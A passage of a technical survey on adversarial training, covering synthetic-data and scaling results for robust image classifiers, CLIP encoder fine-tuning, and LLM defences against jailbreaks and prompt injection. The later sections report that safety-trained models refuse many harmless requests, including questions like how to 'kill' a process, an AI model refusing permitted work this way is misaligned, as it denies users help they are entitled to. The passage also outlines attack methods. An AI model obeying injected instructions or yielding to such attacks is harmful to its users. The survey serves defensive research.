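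That study also replaced the external photographs with 100 million synthetic images. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and RobustBench doesn't count such synthetic images as extra data. A WideResNet-70-16 trained this way reached 66.10% robust accuracy, about the same as with the photographs, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower, at 88.74%. Better generators later removed this gap in clean accuracy.

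A generator can help even when it is trained only on data that was also available to the classifier. One plausible explanation is that the generator's design contains useful assumptions about how images vary, and the new examples reflect those assumptions. A classifier trained on each image only once also has little opportunity to memorise it.

The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted 6 million of them into ten equal groups by how easily a trained discriminator could tell them from real ones. When added to the CIFAR-10 training set, the most realistic group gave networks up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the least realistic group did.

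Synthetic data can also make up for a small network. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, both higher than the much larger WideResNet-70-16 achieved without added images. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, which allows no additional data, a ResNet-18 of nearly the same design reached 82.36% and 50.49% with averaged PGD training.

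The top 37 models on the CIFAR-10 list all use extra images, real or synthetic. The best model without them has 86.10% clean accuracy and 58.09% robust accuracy. Improvements in training alone have therefore raised robust accuracy from 44% to 58%.

Pan and Yao object that the leaderboard mixes so many network designs, training schedules and data sources that nobody can tell which change produced a gain. They also suspect that huge synthetic sets blur the boundary between training and test images. *Rethinking RobustBench*, which they wrote with Tang and other colleagues, investigates whether synthetic images that closely resemble the test images inflate robustness scores. A generator that never saw the test set can still produce close matches, because the training and test images come from the same source. High scores would then be valid for images from that source, but a poorer guide to robustness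 on photographs from elsewhere.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

To see how far more images and larger networks could help, Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs using TRADES with 10 attack steps. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven sets of images that differed in quality as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these agree.

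They fitted the test loss with a formula of a kind that researchers also use for language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B'}{D^\beta} + E'$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the images.

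According to the fits, with good synthetic images (FID 1.76), ten times as much computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images (FID 35.54), the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset 1.9 times, since additional bad images help less.

By this standard, the earlier record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run used 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones, and produced a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Another network, trained without any real CIFAR-10 images, still reached 71.7%.

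They also counted the computation more exactly than the rule of $K + 1$ passes does. Standard training takes about 3 forward runs' worth of computation per update, because the backward run takes twice as much as the forward one. Their adversarial update takes 27:

- The 10 attack steps take 20, since each needs a forward run and a backward run for the input gradient only.
- One forward run on the clean images gives the predictions that the attack tries to change.
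- The TRADES loss takes 6, for forward and backward runs on both clean and altered images.

The ratio is 9, compared with 11 from the simpler rule.

### The predicted ceiling

The fits predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their largest run took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude.

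The estimate of the ceiling depends on the formula. The one above includes a floor on the loss, $E'$, as does a more complex one that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to all the datasets. For images with an FID of 1.76, the two floors are 0.56 and 0.55. A third formula, a power law without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below both. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three approaches as broadly in agreement, which is reasonable over the range they measured. But the runs support the slow rate of improvement better than the exact ceiling, because they don't show whether the loss levels off where the first two formulas predict.

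### Images that people also misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a ceiling in the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the altered versions. The three people then classified the clean versions.

On average, the participants classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, and each did at least 21% worse than on the clean versions. GPT-4 classified 44.12% correctly. If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

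The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had turned the image into a recognisable object of another class. Other invalid images no longer showed a clear object. Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and people's an estimated 96.46%.

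This challenges the assumption behind the budget that the correct label stays the same everywhere in the ball. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the assumption seems to fail for several per cent of the test images. That is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues that images from different classes are far apart, because they measured distances between existing photographs. An ambiguous picture can lie between two photographs without being in the dataset.

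The exact figure of 90.46% is less reliable. It comes from only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the test, and the attack targeted the network, not them. AutoAttack would have produced different images for a different network, and the human score would have been different too. The figure's closeness to the fitted ceiling may be partly luck.

Later studies have not tested the ceiling directly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. These results show the same pattern of slow returns and dependence on quality. However, the study used black-box changes such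 as masks, blur-like corruptions and shifts of style, so its figures are not comparable with AutoAttack scores.

Salvatore and colleagues found that class regions were far too large even in the most robust networks, which is a reason to doubt that these networks now classify images roughly as people do. A network may make human-like mistakes on images close to real photographs and still behave very differently from people on images far from them.

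### The gap to standard networks

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones. *VanillaBench* compares all 186 robust models in four RobustBench lists with standard networks. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to matched design | Exact matches only | Gap to best standard model |
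|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

Robust classifiers trail the best standard models by more than they trail standard models of matched design, partly for reasons unrelated to adversarial training. The best models use newer designs, and many first train on enormous collections of other images. On CIFAR-100, the typical matched model is a WideResNet with 80.75% accuracy, while the best standard model has 96.08%. The matched comparison comes closer to isolating the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but the comparison with the best model is more useful to someone choosing a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 clean test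 images, and the best standard one misclassifies 50.

The averages also combine old and new models, including a few that failed. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, and one network built for provable robustness has 44.73% clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model. The same gap is still 21.21 points for CIFAR-100 and 13.06 points for ImageNet.

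Even the matched comparison is rough. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, nobody had published the accuracy of the same design with standard training, so *VanillaBench* used a related design. It compares WideResNet-70-16 with a much smaller network that has 95.34% accuracy, less than the 96.00% it lists for WideResNet-28-10. With standard training, WideResNet-70-16 would probably exceed 95.34%, in which case the gap is too small. On CIFAR-100, where only 10 of 38 matches are exact, the approximate matches seem to have made the average gap larger.

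Comparing robust and standard networks of the same design has problems too. RobustBench's own WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.22 points below the figure in *VanillaBench* for the same design. The best robust version in the 2023 study of image generators has 92.44%, so its loss is 2.3 or 3.6 points, depending on the reference. The comparison is also unfair because the robust network trained on 20 million synthetic images, while the reference network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

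The reference accuracies labelled "no extra data" are unreliable. The highest one for ImageNet, 91.00%, is the score of CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images outside ImageNet. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. All the numbers here come from the tables.

Combining two networks can recover part of the loss. MixedNUTS blends the predictions of a robust WideResNet-70-16 with those of a more accurate standard network, without training either one further. Compared with the leading single networks of 2023, it changes the scores as follows:

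| Dataset | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single robust network | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single robust network | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the two-network mixture gains 7.9 points in clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points in robust accuracy. Its standard network benefits from extra training data, and running both networks takes more computation for every image.

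### Losses that clean accuracy does not measure

Robust networks are also less confident. Salvatore and colleagues report that when robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 test image correctly, they typically give the label a probability of 60–70%, whereas standard networks often give it at least 95%. An application that accepts only predictions above a fixed confidence threshold would therefore reject many more correct answers from a robust network.

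Some ordinary disturbances also harm robust classifiers more than standard ones. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8 brightness levels classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog was an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions that includes it.

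## The same training applied to vision-language and language models

Training the largest models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers, so they fine-tune an existing model instead, training it a little further on adversarial examples. This can do more kinds of harm than it does to an image classifier, because a general-purpose model can also get worse at tasks the fine-tuning didn't include.

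### Two objectives for CLIP's image encoder

CLIP is a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images. The image encoder turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. To classify a photograph, a program embeds it along with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when CLIP had no labelled training examples for the classes. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so an attack on the encoder also affects them.

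TeCoA (2023) treats the cosine similarities as class scores and trains the image encoder on ImageNet with PGD and cross-entropy. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in this method. The loss involves only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so the encoder's embeddings of other subjects can drift. Cosine similarity also ignores an embedding's length, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily, even though vision-language models use them.

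Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. Let $\phi$ be the encoder in training and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ a frozen copy of the original:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches the ball around the clean image for the image $z$ whose embedding is farthest from the clean image's original embedding, and training reduces that distance. The ball includes the clean image, so a low loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their original values. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. The objective resembles the second term of TRADES, but a frozen copy of the original encoder computes the clean image's embedding.

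Schlarmann and colleagues used 10 PGD steps and two epochs of ImageNet, and estimated the computation at about 0.2% of CLIP's original training. Counting $K + 1 = 11$ passes per image gives a similar figure. Two epochs of 1.28 million images take about 28 million passes, while CLIP's 32 epochs of 400 million images took 12.8 billion. Adversarial training still multiplies the computation per image by 11, but the total is small because it uses so few images.

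### Accuracy before and after

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders with two gradient attacks from AutoAttack. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
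| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, so testing only on ImageNet would miss the losses on other datasets. At the smaller budget, clean accuracy on those datasets fell by 13.1 points with TeCoA and 6.1 with FARE. On photographs of car models, it fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE.

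FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes entirely from PCAM, a dataset where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains cancer. All four robust encoders score about 50% on its clean images, which is no better than guessing. An encoder that gives the same answer to almost every image keeps that score under attack. At 4/255, FARE kept 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA kept 44.0%. Without PCAM, both average about 31%.

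FARE's advantage is clearer inside LLaVA. The scores below average two captioning tests and two question-answering tests:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that were not in the picture. Its score on a test of this error fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with the more robust FARE encoder. But a 10,000-step attack at 4/255 that made LLaVA print a chosen sentence in all 150 trials with the original encoder succeeded in none with FARE trained at that budget. Attacks can still make the captions much worse, as the drop from 65.0 to 26.3 shows.

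### Later work on CLIP

Newer methods mostly change what the encoder learns from. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) again uses text to guide training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) builds attacks from richer class descriptions and still treats balancing clean and robust accuracy as a central problem.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) replaces ImageNet with web images and their captions, and trains with CLIP's original loss. The same loss on ImageNet alone did not help, so the data seem to matter. With 100,000 image-caption pairs, a smaller CLIP encoder averaged 56.07% clean accuracy over 14 datasets and 33.62% under AutoAttack. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the FARE results.

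Adversarial fine-tuning can sharply reduce accuracy on images unlike the training set. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, for encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 42.55% for the original CLIP, 16.36% after TeCoA and 21.10% after FARE. Under 10 steps of PGD at 1/255, the two fine-tuned encoders scored 11.95% and 10.71%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The paper's own defence alters each incoming image to counter a possible attack, without changing the encoder. It scored 53.51% clean and 20.19% under the same attack. Earlier defences that processed images before classification often failed once attackers took the processing into account, so the score under 10 steps of PGD is weak evidence that this defence is robust.

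### Why a gradient step cannot change a word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. A small step in the direction of a gradient's sign has no meaning for these numbers. Raising a pixel's brightness from 100 to 101 makes it slightly lighter, but raising a token number from 100 to 101 substitutes an unrelated token.

A language model looks up a vector for each token before it computes anything else, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those vectors. But a step along that gradient usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token, so an attacker who needs real text has to search over combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 free positions, there are about $10^{90}$ combinations. Practical attacks test a tiny fraction of them, which still takes thousands of runs of the model.

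Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search during training by letting the attack use vectors that match no token. If $E(v_i)$ is the vector of the $i$-th token, the attacked prompt is

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n) + \delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The attack is PGD with ten sign steps. It is targeted: for a harmful request $x$, it raises the probability of a harmful answer $\hat y$. Their method CAT then minimises

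$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

with a weight on each term. The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$. Without some term of this kind, a model can learn to refuse everything, much as the small MNIST networks of 2017 learned to give every image the same label. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and limits how far the probabilities of the two answers move from those of the original model.

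In the experiments, robustness to shifted vectors carried over to attacks on real text, though unevenly. This was not guaranteed, since a text attack can replace or add whole words.

### The computation saved

The comparison is with R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real text during training. The table counts forward and backward runs separately.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
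| Runs per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in the whole training | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues summarise this as a saving of at least 299 times, the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's. CAPO's attack takes less computation, which accounts for a factor of 128.5. Most of the rest comes from training on fewer attacked prompts. Counting repeats, R2D2 used 64,000 and CAPO used 23,040. The times per update are not directly comparable, because R2D2's batches were four times as large.

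Training with ten attack steps is still about ten times slower than fine-tuning without an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a single step on Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights. This lowered the success rate of one text attack by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step training, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more. The result needs wider tests, because they ran only that attack, on 40 requests, and image networks trained with one step have often looked robust until someone ran a different attack.

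### Exam scores and refusals

No single measure is equivalent to "clean accuracy" for a model that writes free text, so Xhonneux and colleagues used several, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (conversations graded out of 10). They also wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data. The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks, one that appends optimised text to the request and one that uses another language model to rewrite it.

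| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Appended text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| with CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

The two versions of Phi-3-mini had nearly the same MMLU scores, but one of them refused about a third of the harmless requests. The R2D2 model scored a respectable 61.7% on MMLU but answered only 42.5% of those requests. It had learned to react partly to the grammar of a request, so it would refuse to tell a story when ordered to but agree when asked politely. The same was true of some harmful requests.

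Such refusals don't show up in the standard MMLU test because it leaves out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. With that formatting, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, and a Zephyr-7B model trained with CAT refused 217.

### The position in 2026

CAT attacks the vectors around each training prompt, but this doesn't cover the many other ways to word the same request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to robust image classifiers' need for many examples. Its remedy, DAT, also resembles the one for images. A second model generates 1,000 new prompts for each harmful request in the training set, and DAT keeps the 16 most effective and perturbs them with continuous attacks.

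*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) keeps the text attacks but changes the training target. In this method, ASD, a frozen copy of the model receives the original harmful request, which it normally refuses. The model in training receives the attacked version and learns to match the copy's token probabilities throughout its own answer. FARE does something similar with embeddings. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which at least one of five attacks succeeded, and the share of 250 safe requests answered. The safe requests come from XSTest and were written to look unsafe.

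| Model | Training | Attack success | MMLU | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | original | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| | DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| | ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD lowered Qwen's score by 0.7 points on MMLU and 52.8 points on XSTest. XSTest is deliberately hard, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Many of the mistakes involved harmless uses of alarming words. Refusals of questions with a double meaning, such as how to "kill" a computer process, rose from 8% to 68%. Both methods include a term that limits how much the model changes on ordinary prompts. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed that term from a short ASD run on Llama, the share of safe requests answered fell from 75.6% to zero.

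The computation required has also risen again. On Llama, ASD evaluated roughly 228,000 attack attempts in each of its seven rounds. Methods that still use continuous attacks need less computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest examples and reports lower attack success than CAT and CAPO at similar computation and usefulness.

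### No agreed budget for text

The perturbation budget for an image limits an attack to changes that should leave the correct answer the same. Text has no accepted equivalent, because adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), the first study to fine-tune CLIP's text encoder adversarially, left out attacks that change whole tokens because they often change the meaning.

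A budget on word vectors doesn't determine which sentences an attacker may write. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε separately for each model, from 0.05 to 0.3 relative to the average size of its vectors, and attacks with no limit on the vectors broke every model they trained. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) limits changes to a radius around each vector. Published success rates therefore depend on which text attacks the evaluators ran and for how long, and rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

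The goal also differs. Hu and colleagues note that an image classifier should give an image the same label under attack, while a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. A language model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score, whereas a classifier that gives every image the same label has low robust accuracy. The safety score therefore means little without a separate measure of usefulness.

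Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while working for a user, is closer to the image case because there is a correct answer to preserve, namely the response the model would have given without the hidden text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model's probabilities on the clean input as its reference and searches for up to 240 injections per training example. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over six tests of usefulness rose from 46.9% to 47.5% after training, while the success rate of one strong attack fell from 100% to 12.3%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the average rose from 88.9% to 89.1%. These tests don't include XSTest or anything like it, so they can't rule out a rise in needless refusals.

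Training the 8-billion-weight model took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours, and also required commercial models to write and judge the attacks. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished injections to train the 27-billion-weight model in 56 processor-hours. They had also tried training on continuous perturbations of the word vectors, which was faster, but did not find it effective against prompt injection.
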